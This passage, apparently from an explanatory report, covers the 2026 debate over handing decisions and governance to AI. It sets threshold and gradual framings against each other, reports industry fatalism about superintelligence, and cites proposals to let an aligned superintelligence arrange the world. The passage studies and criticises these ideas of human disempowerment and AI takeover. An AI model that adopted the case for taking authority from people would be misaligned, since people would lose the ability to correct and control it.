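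This view sets a threshold of competence at which people ought to delegate, but it doesn't settle whether they could take the decisions back. The critics in the report, who warned of a "slippery slope" to losing free will, also assumed a threshold. They thought each handover would make the next more likely until people could no longer reverse course. They have a point about the supporters' test. If all that matters is whether AI decides better, and AI keeps improving, people should eventually hand over everything.

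The stopping point has to come from some other principle, and Amodei has sometimes offered one. Mills quotes him as saying there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions than AI. But Amodei also said in February that people would want to hand life-critical decisions over to AI.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Axios stood by its report. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes handing governance to AI but has mixed views on automating tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Constantin (2026) adds in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei would accept limits on how autonomously AI builds the next AI systems, and would accept slowing or stopping some uses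 to give people time to adapt to job losses. According to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), he also said that people may want to keep doing some things that AI does better, so that they still understand and control what matters.

Amodei uses the threshold framing for governance, where he draws a fixed line, and something closer to the continuous framing for tasks, where he weighs benefits against speed and disruption. But a government consists largely of tasks. A state could automate the drafting of bills, then the checking of budgets, then the hearing of appeals, without ever deciding to hand governance to AI. His line rules out an open transfer of power, but preventing a gradual one would take a further rule about accumulated tasks.

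The position of Amodei's rivals has a similar structure. Castro reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and suggests that the two sides may be closer in practice than they sound. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This is a threshold rule, but it limits AI's capabilities rather than what people delegate to it. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products.

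Others reject the distinction between tasks and governance. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that replacing people with machines is itself undemocratic because nobody voted for it. On this view, as in the continuous framing, the harm is already happening, and a promise to keep AI out of government comes too late to address it.

#### Insiders who think it is unavoidable

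The clearest example of fatalism is in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an essay published two weeks before the Axios report. An employee of a large AI company told Ruxandra Teslo that he saw no alternative to rule by AI once people achieve superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point". He didn't want this outcome, but preferred it to everyone dying.

His reasoning contains two thresholds. He thinks people have already passed the point where they could stop superintelligence, and that permanent disempowerment will follow once it arrives. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other. Even if nobody can stop the technology, people might still decide how much authority to give it. And if superintelligence would make disempowerment unavoidable, that is a strong reason to check whether it can't be stopped.

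Teslo reports that such resignation is common in San Francisco, though this is one writer's impression after three weeks there. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. This figure is an estimate rather than a survey result, and it refers to people who support a handover, not those who merely expect one.

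The essay also describes a point of no return that some people want to cross. In Teslo's account, the blogger Scott Alexander favours building a godlike AI, making sure that it shares human values, and then asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". People would cross this point knowingly, in a single step. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever be sure enough of such an AI. If the step is irreversible, that doubt is a good reason to delay it, because people can still hand over power later but may be unable to take it back once they have.

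In *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture, Ball (2026) attacks the sense of inevitability. He says people in the industry agree on this future because they share an intuition that it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Mowshowitz (2026) is less hopeful in *Being Against Handoverism*. He finds every alternative to a handover unstable or at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place. For him, the important threshold is therefore the decision to build it, which comes before any handover and leaves less time to act.

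Mowshowitz also quotes Teslo as saying that some AI developers want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. They are in the same position as the four companies that would each pause if the others did. A binding agreement or law that applied to all of them might stop them, even if each is right that it can't stop alone.
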